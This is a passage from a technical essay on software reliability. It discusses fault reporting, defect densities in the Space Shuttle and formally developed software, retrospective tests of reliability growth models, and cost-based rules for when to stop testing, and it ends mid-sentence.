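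Service records often lack repeat reports of the same fault. Shape of Code points out that one person may experience a fault many times but report it only once, while others never report it. Some researchers do not record duplicates, and some reporting systems discourage them by showing users similar problems already reported. Across the KDE desktop software projects, about 7% of reported problems were duplicates. If users reported the same fraction of failures from every fault, all the rates would be too low but the shares in Adams's table would be correct. If they stop reporting well-known problems, the record understates the common faults, and failures are even more concentrated in those faults than they appear.

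The number of users also complicates estimates of a fault's failure rate, because the rate is the number of failures divided by total use. An influx of new users can produce a burst of reports about an old fault even if it affects each person no more often than before.

Averages over all customers also hide large differences between them. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) studied two years of field failures in an operating system with several million lines of code. It classified the conditions that had turned each fault into a failure, such as a heavy workload, a restart, recovery from another error or an unusual hardware configuration. Failures from different conditions peaked at different times after release, and some faults stayed dormant for years. This contradicts the assumption that each fault has one constant failure rate for every customer.

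For example, a fault might cause a failure every five years at the one site in a thousand with a particular disk controller, and never at other sites. Its average MTTF across all sites is 5,000 years, which puts it in Adams's rarest class, but for the affected customers it is one of the most common faults. Differences like this strengthen Adams's case for installing fixes only where the problem has occurred, because a customer who has encountered a fault once is likely to have the conditions that cause it.

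### Rare for one machine, frequent across a fleet

Wagner and Fischer convert incidents into calendar time by multiplying the number of users by the tasks each performs per day. If a fault causes a failure in one task in a million, a user who performs 20 tasks a day will see that failure about once in 137 years. With 100,000 such users, the fault causes two failures a day.

On a million machines running continuously, a fault in Adams's rarest class, with an MTTF of 5,000 years, causes 200 failures a year. If the program has 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, the 334 in this class cause about 67,000 failures a year. That is still only 0.8% of the fleet's 8.4 million failures, because a larger fleet multiplies the failures from every fault equally. A manufacturer that has to answer 67,000 support calls may find the repairs worthwhile even though each customer gains almost nothing from them.

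A large fleet also exposes rare faults sooner. A 5,000-year fault takes an average of 50 years to appear among 100 machines but less than two days among a million, if the machines are used in similar ways and somebody reports the failure.

An MTTF of 5,000 years corresponds to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, about 23 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ that regulators set for critical aircraft functions. A single fault from the rarest class in Adams's table would break that limit if it could cause a catastrophic failure.

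## Defect counts in mature, heavily tested software

Engineers usually express the number of faults in a program as defect density, or faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC). A program of 200,000 lines with 50 known faults has a density of 50/200, or 0.25 per KLOC. The lowest published densities for delivered software are a few hundredths of a fault per KLOC, and the highest averages for commercial code are more than 100 times that. Some of this gap reflects better engineering, but people also differ in what they count as a fault, how they count lines and how long they observe the software.

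### What the figure includes

Ladkin lists two similar defect densities that are based on different line counts. Les Hatton, a specialist in writing safer C programs, reached about 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines. Praxis, a British company that writes its specifications in mathematical notation, reached 0.22 per thousand lines on SHOLIS, which advises on helicopter landings aboard ships. Praxis counted all 27,000 source lines, including comments and annotations. If only half of those lines were executable, SHOLIS would have 0.44 defects per thousand executable lines, nearly twice Hatton's figure.

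Defect density also depends on which code is counted as part of the program. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) lists the Space Shuttle's primary flight software at about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million lines used to build, test and simulate it. Dividing the flight software's faults by the combined total would make its defect density look less than a quarter as high.

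People also disagree about what counts as a defect. In 1992, during the Shuttle Endeavour's rendezvous with an Intelsat satellite, its flight software failed to produce a result the crew needed. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the calculation mixed single- and double-precision numbers and did not converge. The requirements had specified that precision, so IBM, which wrote the software, could maintain that it had coded it correctly. The failure counts as a defect if software must do what its users need, but not if it only has to meet its written requirements.

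Another contractor, Intermetrics, had already used an automatic tool to search the flight software for arithmetic of this kind. The tool found over 3,400 assignments that mixed precisions, or about eight per KLOC. Some lost no information, and somebody had to check each one to find out whether it could cause a failure. To save money, the Shuttle programme limited the detailed checks to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. Any automatic scan of source code raises the same difficulty, because it counts suspicious patterns whether or not they can cause failures.

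The density also depends on how much people have used the program, since they can count only the faults they have found. Suppose a program of a million lines starts with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, which is a true density of 1 per KLOC. Its users would find:

| Combined use since release | Faults found | Apparent density, per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 46 | 0.05 |
| 100 years | 191 | 0.19 |
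| 1,000 years | 551 | 0.55 |

A program with few users can therefore have a lower published density than a popular program with fewer faults.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Shuttle software records are detailed enough to follow individual faults for years. For each fault, IBM noted the lines of code involved, how long it had been there and why nobody had caught it earlier. Programmers then corrected the step in their process that had let it through and searched the rest of the software for similar faults.

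*Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001), an account from the contractor that later maintained the software, gives an average of less than 0.1 defects per thousand modified lines over the previous five years. A typical release changed 2% to 3% of the code, or roughly 8,000 to 13,000 lines, so at that density it introduced about one defect at most. The figure doesn't cover the much larger amount of unchanged code.

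Orr (2015), who tested parts of the Space Shuttle's flight software before the first flight in 1981, gives a count for the whole program in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. He reports that when Challenger was lost in January 1986, in an accident unrelated to software, the program still contained over 300 errors that were found over the next 25 years. Using the 1990s size of 420,000 lines, that is about 0.7 errors per KLOC, or seven times the upper figure for modified lines. The true density was higher if any errors remained undiscovered when the Shuttle stopped flying in 2011.

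Most of these errors were probably not dangerous. An analysis in 1986 found that about one in 50 of the errors in the software for ascent and re-entry could have killed the crew. At that rate, 300 errors would include about six of this kind. By early 1993, according to the National Research Council, the Shuttle programme had recorded 16 potentially catastrophic errors in released versions, eight of them in code that had flown. None of the eight caused a failure in flight, but 12 less severe errors did, and three of those threatened the mission.

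Some known faults were deliberately left in the software. One Shuttle mission in 1992 flew with 50 waivers, which are formal decisions to accept a known problem instead of delaying the flight. Three of these covered potentially fatal errors that crews could encounter only by breaking established procedures or exceeding the Shuttle's assumed limits.

IBM calculated that it found 98% of errors before it first released each version. Such a percentage can only count errors known so far, so it falls as more are found after release. If 98 errors were found before release and 2 after, finding another 2 would lower the figure to about 96%.

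One potentially fatal fault had been in the Shuttle software since before the first flight. If a particular change in the abort procedure came within 1.5 seconds of a switch in the fuel supply, the small jets that control the Shuttle's attitude would lose their fuel. The backup software could not have recovered from this. The fault flew on 24 missions before IBM's testers found it in March 1986. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997), which presents a method for deciding when to stop testing the Shuttle software, assumes that a release has no failures left once it has run for years without a new report. The 1986 discovery weakens that assumption, since faults can evidently stay hidden through years of testing and flight.

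### Published densities compared

*Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) plots average defect densities that Capers Jones collected for organisations at each level of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level rating of how disciplined an organisation's software process is. The table shows the densities for the lowest and highest levels alongside the other figures.

| Software | Defects per KLOC | Stage of life | Method of counting | Source |
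|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations at maturity level 1 | 7.5 | Delivered | Industry average | Hall |
| Organisations at maturity level 5 | 1.05 | Delivered | Industry average | Hall |
| C code written to Hatton's rules | 0.24 | Not stated | Executable lines only | Ladkin |
| SHOLIS, 1997 | 0.22 | Delivered | All source lines, with comments | Ladkin |
| Mondex smart card security, 1999 | 0.04 | Delivered | All source lines, with comments | Ladkin |
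| Shuttle, changes over five years to 2001 | Under 0.1 | Released | Modified lines only | Ogletree |
| Shuttle, whole program in January 1986 | About 0.7 | Nearly five years after first flight | Errors found over the next 25 years | Orr |

The lowest figures come from very few defects. Mondex had about 100,000 lines, so 0.04 per KLOC is four defects. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for a count of four is about 1 to 10, or 0.01 to 0.10 per KLOC. SHOLIS had about six defects, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.48 per KLOC. These ranges hardly overlap, so Praxis probably did improve between the two projects, if it tracked defects in both for similar periods. Hall's chart also shows a Praxis project from 2001 with 0.087 per KLOC, which is about twice the Mondex density but within the Mondex interval.

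In early 2004, Ladkin and three other specialists agreed, based on professional judgement and not a survey, that good current practice achieves less than one defect per thousand delivered lines of code. The Shuttle software as a whole, despite extraordinary care, was only slightly below that level on a 25-year count. The comparison is unfair to the Shuttle because few programs have been searched for faults for so long.

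### Why density does not determine the failure rate

At 0.1 faults per KLOC, a program of a million lines contains 100 faults. If each caused a failure once in 5,000 years, the program would have an MTTF of 50 years. If the faults followed the proportions Adams found, the MTTF would be about 14 months. If all 100 belonged to the class that causes failures most often, with one failure per fault every 1.58 years, it would be less than six days. For the program to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each fault would have to cause an average of 10⁻¹¹ failures per hour, or one failure in 11 million years.

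These cases have the same density, but their failure rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate without requiring the per-fault rates, but only because it uses the hours of operation as well as the number of faults. A lower density doesn't guarantee a much lower failure rate either. Removing the third of Adams's faults that cause failures least often cuts the density by a third but the failure rate by less than 1%.

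In September 1981, a Shuttle crew was using a simulator to practise an emergency landing in Spain when a software fault locked up all four primary flight computers. The computers ran identical copies of the software, so having four gave no protection. The fault could cause the lockup only if three main engines failed and the computers detected the third failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. Orr puts the probability at less than one in 240.

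The other fault affected the commands that separate the booster rockets and fuel tank. If two parts of the program ran in the same processing cycle, the delay between the "arm" and "fire" commands changed, and the hardware might not respond correctly. Orr puts the probability of that timing at one in six. In June 1984, Discovery came within six seconds of lifting off with this fault before an unrelated problem stopped the launch. IBM's engineers then raised the issue, and a hardware test in August confirmed the danger. NASA delayed the next attempt by two days to install a correction. Each of these faults added the same amount to the defect density, about 0.002 per KLOC.

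How people operate a system can also turn a harmless fault into a certain failure. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes how, in September 2004, a countdown timer at an air traffic control centre near Los Angeles reached zero and shut down the system that controllers used to talk to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration had known about the fault and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, which kept the timer from running out. When they missed a restart, the shutdown disrupted about 800 flights, and the backup system failed within a minute of starting. The software had the same number of faults per thousand lines of code before and after the missed restart.

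The National Research Council's 1996 case study presents a more optimistic view of fault density, treating it as proportional to failure intensity. A developer whose process reliably produces a known density could then predict reliability. This works only if the mix of common and rare faults is the same across programs, but the share of common faults varied considerably even among Adams's nine products.

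Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA's risk assessment put the chance that a flight software error would cause a catastrophic failure during ascent at one in 4,400. An ascent takes about eight and a half minutes, so this is roughly 0.0016 per hour, more than a million times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. The figure is a calculation, since no software error ever destroyed a Shuttle, and it includes emergencies that crews would rarely face. Even so, the risk is much higher than people might infer from 0.1 defects per KLOC.

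### What careful processes and proof achieve

Careful development seems to leave far fewer faults. In the averages Hall plots, fault density falls at every step up the maturity scale, from 7.5 per KLOC to 6.24, 4.73, 2.29 and 1.05. Praxis's best figure is 26 times lower still. Preventing faults also has an advantage over testing for them, because a reviewer who reads the relevant line, or a proof that covers it, can catch a fault however rarely it causes a failure. Random testing rarely reaches a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years.

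Praxis's method, called Correctness by Construction, aims to catch each mistake as soon as possible after it is made. Engineers write the specification in a formal notation with exact mathematical meaning, which forces them to consider every case, including errors. They check the specification for contradictions before designing the program. They then write the code in a language such as SPARK, which lets them prove that whole classes of error, such as those that would halt a running program, cannot occur. In one project, the team found 57 specification errors while working out the architecture, before those errors could spread into the design and code. One specification error survived into operation.

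Hall reports that this approach costs no more than conventional development and that Praxis routinely offers a warranty on the result. He is enthusiastic about formal methods but dismisses the idea that they can produce software with zero defects. In his view, neither proof nor testing guarantees correctness. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong or omit something important. The calculation that failed on Endeavour matched its requirements, so a proof against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

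It is also hard to separate the effect of proof from the other things careful teams do. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers that Praxis developed partly with formal methods. According to Tian's (2014) summary for students in *Empirical Software Engineering*, the formally developed code was no better overall before delivery but did better in unit testing and after delivery. However, the program also had simple, independent components, and the team combined formal methods with other improvements.

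The same problem affects the maturity ratings. Organisations with a high rating may also have better staff, larger budgets or more stable requirements. Ladkin argues that nobody has demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a process model and software quality. Jones's averages suggest such a correlation, but it is hard to say how much of the sevenfold difference is real without knowing how long each organisation tracked its software and how it counted defects. Ladkin has more confidence in mathematical methods, which he says demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors, but he doesn't think they can support claims of ultra-low rates of dangerous failure.

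A good record on small changes may not carry over to large ones. The Shuttle team had the highest maturity rating when it began work on a new system for filtering commands to the payload, its largest change to that part of the software in more than a decade. Ogletree reports that the code reached the testers with more errors than expected and that delivery slipped by two months. The most complex new module scored three times as high as any existing module on a standard complexity measure. The testers caught many of the errors before release, but the project could not rely on the defect density it had achieved when changing 2% or 3% of familiar code at a time.

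Maintenance can also undo earlier gains. American regulators studied 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to faulty software. According to the National Research Council, 192 of those 242 recalls came from defects that developers introduced when changing the software after its initial development. The sample includes only faults serious enough for a recall, so it can't give the share of all faults that come from maintenance. The recalls show, however, that a defect count may not fall over years of service if programmers keep changing the code.

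Very careful development also takes a lot of people. About 275 supported the Shuttle software in the 1990s, or one for every 1,500 lines of flight code. The National Research Council's 2007 study found that developers of critical systems generally use the same methods as ordinary commercial developers, with many more reviews, much more testing and more documentation. Even if a team matched Praxis's 0.04 defects per KLOC on a million-line program, 40 faults would remain. For the whole program to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each fault could cause a failure only about once every 4.6 million years on average.

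## Retrospective tests of the models' forecasts

A growth model forecasts how often a program will fail, which users can't learn from a defect count. Anyone with an old failure log can check how good those forecasts would have been. The analyst fits the model to the first i waits between failures, ignoring the rest of the log, then forecasts the next wait and compares it with the one the testers recorded. The analyst then adds the recorded wait to the data, fits the model again, and repeats the process to the end of the log.

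Comparing one forecast with the actual time to the next failure shows very little about a model's accuracy. If that time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 hours, it will be under an hour about one time in ten, so a short wait doesn't prove that a forecast of 10 hours was wrong. The forecast is a probability distribution, and the tester has to judge a long series of distributions from one outcome each.

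### The u-plot

Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the next failure comes within t hours. After the failure, the tester evaluates F at the actual wait and calls the result u. A u of 0.1 means the growth model gave a 10% chance to a wait that short or shorter. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the u values fall below 0.1 in the long run and half fall below 0.5.

To draw a u-plot, the tester sorts the n values of u and plots the k-th smallest at a height of k/(n + 1). If the forecasts are correct, the points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that failures came sooner than forecast, so the growth model was too optimistic, while points below it mean that the model was too pessimistic.

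In this invented example, growth models A and B both forecast exponential waits, in hours:

| Actual wait | Mean forecast by A | u for A | Mean forecast by B | u for B | Likelihood of B divided by that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.53 | 7 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.61 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 18 | 0.32 | 9 | 0.54 | 1.36 |

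With five forecasts, the heights are 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. A's largest u is 0.61, so its last point lies 0.22 above the diagonal, and A looks too optimistic. B's points lie below the diagonal by at most 0.12.

A growth model whose predictions are too optimistic early in the log and too pessimistic later can still have a good u-plot, because the errors cancel out. Testers use a companion graph, the y-plot, to find such trends.

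### The prequential likelihood ratio

"Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". For each failure, the tester calculates the forecast's probability density at the actual wait t, which for an exponential forecast with mean M is (1/M)e^(−t/M). For the first wait of two hours, the density is 0.082 under A and 0.119 under B, a ratio of 1.46 in B's favour. Multiplying the five ratios in the last column gives 2.3, so B has forecast this log better so far. This is weak evidence, but if B kept the same advantage over 50 failures, the ratio would reach about 4,800.

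*New ways to get accurate reliability measures* (Brocklehurst and Littlewood, 1992) uses the u-plot to detect systematic differences between forecasts and outcomes, and the likelihood ratio to choose between two growth models. Forecasts that fluctuate widely from one failure to the next may have a good u-plot because their errors cancel out, but each bad forecast lowers their likelihood.

### No growth model forecasts best everywhere

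Growth models can give very different answers about the same program. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) presented techniques to help users choose the most suitable model for a particular program, rather than the best one in general. They called this a partial solution. In a doctoral thesis, Abdel-Ghaly (1986) applied the techniques to several growth models and real data sets. Accuracy varied, which suggested that users can't trust any one growth model on every program.

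An engineer therefore has to choose a growth model by how well it has forecast failures in the same program. That record exists only after many failures, and the model that best forecast the last 50 may not be the best for the next 50.

The u-plot can also correct a growth model's forecasts. Suppose A next forecasts a mean of 20 hours, which implies an even chance of failure within 13.9 hours. The middle one of A's five u values was 0.32, so half of the failures have come by the time A gives a probability of 0.32. For the new forecast, that time is 7.8 hours. The corrected forecast therefore gives an even chance of failure within 7.8 hours. In general, if G is the curve through the points of the u-plot, the corrected probability is

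F\*(t) = G(F(t))

Sarah Brocklehurst and colleagues published this method, called recalibration, in 1990. Littlewood, one of her co-authors, writes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996) that a growth model's past errors can often be used to correct its forecasts. He had claimed earlier, in *Forecasting Software Reliability* (1989), that recalibration improves accuracy in certain circumstances. The main requirement is that the error be steady. If model A's forecasts have been too optimistic for 50 failures and then become too pessimistic, the correction makes them worse.

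Small failure logs limit both the test and the correction. With 100 correct forecasts, the u-plot is rarely more than about 0.13 from the diagonal by chance, but with 20 the distance can easily reach 0.25. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), a mailing-list exchange with Littlewood, Derek Jones argued that larger data sets are still needed to validate the u-plot. Littlewood agreed that published data are scarce.

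### Forecasts of field defects at Tandem

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, tested forecasts against the experience of Tandem Computers' customers, who expected their systems to run continuously. He forecast the number of defects left in the software rather than a failure rate, because he found it too hard to convert hours of testing into hours of customer use. The data came from the final testing of parts of four releases. For confidentiality, he scaled all the figures so that Release 1 had 10,000 hours of testing and 100 defects.

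Wood fitted nine growth models to the defect data from each release and published the comparison for Release 1. Customers and Tandem's staff found another 34 defects in that release in the first year after testing, so a correct forecast of the total would have been 134.

| Growth model | Forecast total after 10 weeks | After 14 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 98 | 129 | 133 |
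| Goel-Okumoto, S-shaped | 71 | 91 | 102 |
| Gompertz | 96 | 107 | 112 |
| Yamada Raleigh | 77 | 98 | 111 |
| Yamada exponential | 152 | 204 | 213 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 140 | 161 | 160 |
| Littlewood | 757 | 735 | 462 |
| Defects found so far | 75 | 93 | 100 |

The two missing growth models, Weibull and Hossain-Dahiya, extend Goel-Okumoto and gave the same results. The S-shaped curve, which assumes that early testing finds few defects, forecast a total of 71 when testers had already found 75.

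Goel-Okumoto did best even though it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which Nagel and Skrivan's experiments contradict. Wood's scoring method probably helped it. The total predicted by Littlewood's growth model includes many faults so rare that nobody would encounter them within a year, so comparing it with one year of field defects makes the model look worse than it may be. The Musa-Okumoto growth model doesn't predict a total, so Wood used the number of defects it predicted by the time Goel-Okumoto would have found 90% of the remaining defects. He suspected that this artificial rule partly explained the model's fairly good result.

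Across the releases, the final Goel-Okumoto forecasts of remaining defects compare with the first year as follows:

| Release | Forecast | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so most of its defects were unlikely to be found. Its testing also overlapped with that of Release 3, which was very similar. When Wood treated the two releases as one program that gained new code halfway through, he forecast 33 remaining defects, and users found 28.

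The forecasts were this good only at the end of testing. After 71% of the test hours for Release 3, the Goel-Okumoto model predicted 109 remaining defects, nearly five times its final forecast. Wood wanted the predicted total to change by no more than about 10% from week to week, which usually took about 60% of the test period to achieve. Even then, the 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the number of remaining defects.

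The models forecast much better with execution time than with calendar time. For Release 4, Wood could get no forecast from calendar time until week 15, and the forecast total of defects then fell from 457 to 85 in four weeks. With execution time, the forecast stayed between 48 and 52, and the actual total was 51. Measuring testing by the number of test cases also gave poor forecasts, because testers ran many short, simple tests early on.

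Wood's results depend partly on choices that another company would have to make for itself. He combined two releases and added other teams' test hours for Release 4, though he says differences already visible during testing prompted both changes. He also preferred his curve-fitting method to maximum likelihood partly because it agreed slightly better with the field data. Maximum likelihood would have forecast 20 remaining defects for Release 4 instead of 10. Wood concluded that no single method seemed able to handle every release.

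### Why a good fit is not a good forecast

In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) fitted nine growth models to each of 88 GitHub projects, using about 384,000 defect reports. Another 261 fits to individual releases brought the total to 1,053. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average R² for whole projects ranged from 0.896 for the S-shaped Goel-Okumoto curve to 0.979 for the log-logistic curve, which allows the failure rate to rise before it falls. The ordinary Goel-Okumoto curve averaged 0.935.

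These scores don't measure forecasting accuracy, because Mičko and colleagues scored each curve on the same data they used to fit it. They warn that a growth model can fit well and forecast badly, and they cite an earlier study of five projects in which the Weibull curve fitted best but forecast worst.

A high R² is also easy to achieve with a running total, because the total can only go up. Suppose failures accumulate in proportion to the square root of time. A straight line, which assumes that the program isn't improving at all, still has an R² of 0.96 over the test period. If the test lasted 100 hours and the engineer extends the line to 400, it overestimates total failures by 73%.

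Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, used the first half of each of 60 historical data sets to forecast the cumulative number of defects throughout the second half. For each project they fitted six traditional curves and kept the one that fitted the first half best. The chosen curves had a median error of 15.5%, compared with 11.9% for a neural network that they had trained on artificial defect histories generated from four growth models. By their count, the network did better on 38 data sets, did worse on 21 and tied on one.

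Networks trained on real histories from other projects did worse than the one trained on artificial histories, and adding too much artificial data also reduced accuracy. All four growth models behind the artificial data assume perfect repair and a finite number of defects, so the network learned from curves that always level off. The comparison may also favor the network, because the curve that best fits the first half of a data set doesn't always best forecast the second.

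A forecast with a 15% error in the cumulative total can have a much larger error in the number of defects still to be found. If testers have found 80 defects by the halfway point and reach 100 by the end, a forecast of 115 is only 15% too high, but it implies 35 new defects when testers find only 20.

### The next failure and the distant target

These tests cover only short-range forecasts. A u-plot usually tests forecasts of the next failure, Kim and colleagues tested forecasts over a period as long as the time already elapsed, and Wood tested forecasts over one year of customer use. A customer who asks for a much lower failure rate needs a far longer forecast. In the earlier worked example, the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto forecasts of the next wait after 50 failures agree, so observing that wait would do little to show which model is better. Yet their forecasts of the total testing needed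 differ by a factor of about 80. Recalibrating either model on its first 50 forecasts would not show which long-range forecast to believe.

A growth model can forecast the next test failure well and still give the wrong failure rate for customers if testing does not imitate how they use the software. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) questions how faults found in testing relate to those customers experience, since managers probably care more about finding many faults than about imitating customers.

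### Avionics guidance, the National Research Council and the case for modest goals

DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for airborne software, offers no method for predicting software reliability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C also warns engineers not to treat the rigour of software development as a failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, does recommend statistical testing, but its tables give credit for long operation without failure, whereas a growth model extrapolates from failures that programmers have repaired.

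Daniels and Tudor agree with the avionics guidance. They point out that 10,000 hours without failure give much more confidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, even if neither program has a known fault at the end. This is consistent with growth models. Under Duane's law with b = 1/2, for example, the second program would have about four more failures in the next 10,000 hours. A stronger objection is that the chance of failure may depend on the date or on stored data. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and fail the next day, and no u-plot drawn before then would reveal the problem.

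The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) adds practical reasons to doubt growth models used during development. Developers often work until a program passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a model to, and passing proves little if the tests were not thorough. Failure rates from real operation arrive too late for cheap corrections. The council therefore prefers predictions based on measures such as how much code has changed recently and how complex it is. These doubts are compatible with Wood's results, since he got usable forecasts only late in the final tests.

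Littlewood defended growth models in 1996, arguing that although none is always accurate, engineers can usually get accurate reliability measures from a failure log and can check whether to trust them. In his 2025 exchange with Jones, he said that later models had brought only very minor gains in accuracy, and that engineers could often do as well by applying several existing ones and checking their forecasts. But he limited his defence to modest levels of reliability, because the test times for ultra-high reliability become astronomical. His example of a modest goal is the computer protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its designers originally needed a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, but a review of the whole plant's safety case showed that 10⁻³ was enough.

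## Decision analysis: when to stop testing and release

Every hour of testing costs money, and testers find fewer faults in later hours. At some point another hour costs more than it saves, and Okumoto and Goel published a formula for that point in 1980. Under other stopping rules, testing continues until the program reaches a required level of reliability, regardless of cost. This is the usual approach for safety-critical software.

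### Weighing testing against failures in the field

Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate Okumoto and Goel's rule. Let c₁ be the cost of removing a fault during testing, c₂ the higher cost of removing it after release, and c₃ the cost of an hour of testing. If a program has a faults on average and testers find m(T) of them by hour T, the expected total cost is

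C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂(a − m(T)) + c₃T

One more hour of testing finds λ(T) faults on average and saves c₂ − c₁ on each. The total cost stops falling when this saving equals the cost of the hour:

λ(T) = c₃/(c₂ − c₁)

In the Goel-Okumoto growth model λ(T) = abe^(−bT), so the best release time is

T = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

If this comes out negative, testing never pays for itself.

Suppose that a = 100, b = 0.01 per hour, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 11 and c₃ = 1. Testing should stop when the failure rate falls to 0.1 per hour, which happens after 100 × ln 10, or about 230 hours. By then, testers have found 90 faults, and 10 remain. Finding nine of those ten would take another 230 hours, which would cost about 230 and save only 90 in repairs.

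The number of faults left at the best release time is c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁)), which doesn't depend on how many the program had at the start. If it started with 200 faults, testing should last 69 hours longer, but 10 faults would still remain at release.

If a fault costs 100 times as much after release (c₂ = 1,100), the best release time rises to 700 hours. The expected number of remaining faults is then 0.09, so there is still a 9% chance that at least one remains.

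| Hours of testing | Faults left | Total cost if c₂ = 11 | Total cost if c₂ = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 37 | 568 | 40,630 |
| 230 | 10 | 430 | 11,348 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 518 | 2,513 |
| 700 | 0.09 | 801 | 900 |

Underestimating the cost of failures is more expensive than overestimating it. A company that tests for 230 hours when c₂ is really 1,100 pays nearly 13 times the minimum, while one that tests for 700 hours when c₂ is 11 pays less than twice the minimum.

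A hundredfold rise in c₂ only triples the test time here because the Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. The same rule gives very different release times for the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves in the earlier comparison, even though the curves agreed after 50 failures. When c₂ rises from 11 to 1,100, the best release time under the Goel-Okumoto curve rises from 32 hours to 65. Under the Musa-Okumoto curve, it rises from 396 hours to about 44,000, or five years of continuous running.

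### Deciding without knowing the number of faults

Okumoto and Goel's formula requires a value for a, which nobody knows during testing. Dalal and Mallows (1988) treated stopping as a sequential decision, in which a manager looks at the number of faults found so far and chooses each day whether to continue. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a tutorial named after their paper, explains the method. Let f be the cost of a day's testing, c the saving on each fault found before release, and μ the per-fault rate. If the program has many faults, the best policy is to stop as soon as the number found, k, satisfies

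k ≤ (f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ

After t days, testers have found a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of the faults, so if they have found k faults, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) remain. Multiplying the number remaining by μ gives the current failure rate, and testing stops when that rate falls to f/c. This is Okumoto and Goel's threshold, but the number of remaining faults is estimated from k.

The number of faults found is useful only because the manager is unsure how many to expect. If the total has a Poisson distribution with a known mean, the number found gives no information about the number left, and the manager could fix the release date in advance. Dalal and Mallows let the mean vary between modules according to a gamma distribution, because fault totals vary more than a single Poisson distribution allows. A high count then suggests that many more faults remain. With the costs in the first example, testing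 stops at hour 230 if testers have found 90 faults. If the program started with 150, they will have found about 135 by then, and testing continues until hour 271, when about 10 remain.

The tutorial applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, each with a 2% chance per day of discovery. If a day of testing costs five times the saving on one bug, testing stops after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and 261 left. If a day costs the same as the saving on one bug, testing continues until about day 161, when 50 bugs are left. The simulation makes every bug equally easy to find, as the rule assumes, so it doesn't show how well the rule works on real software. Dalal and Mallows also extended their theory to several classes of bug.

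Nagaraju and Fiondella tested a cost rule on a real log of 397 faults, simulating a team that has to decide as failures arrive. They used invented costs of $100 for each fault found in testing, $15,000 for each one found later and $20 per unit of test time. They refitted the Goel-Okumoto model every 500 time units and recalculated the best release time. A team following the rule would have released at time 30,500. Judging by the faults that appeared later in the log, this would have cost $2.32 million, 21% more than releasing at the best time, 79,397.

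Such early recommendations are likely whenever the growth model underestimates the remaining faults, as the Goel-Okumoto model tends to do when faults have unequal rates. Nagaraju and Fiondella suggest waiting until several successive refits recommend release. Waiting for 20 more refits would have cut the excess cost to about 5%, and releasing at time 51,000 would have cut it to 0.3%. But they found these delays in hindsight, using one log, so a team with a different program wouldn't know how long to wait.

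### Stopping at a reliability target

The cheapest release may be too unreliable for its users. In the first example, the program fails about once every ten hours when testing stops. In *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, Yamada and Osaki (1985) minimise cost subject to a reliability requirement. If the customer requires a failure rate of no more than 0.01 per hour, testing has to last 461 hours and the total cost rises from 430 to 570. If testing were cheap enough, the cheapest release would already exceed the customer's reliability target, and the requirement would make no difference.

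A target can also limit the number of faults left. In *Buying with Exact Confidence*, Dalal and Mallows derive a stopping rule that leaves at most m faults with a chosen probability. The rule works for any initial number of faults above m, but it assumes that testers know the distribution of the times at which faults appear. Like a low defect density, a limit on remaining faults doesn't guarantee a low failure rate.

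Schneidewind argues that economic or time-to-market criteria cannot decide when to deploy software on which lives depend. His rule for the Space Shuttle's flight software has two conditions:

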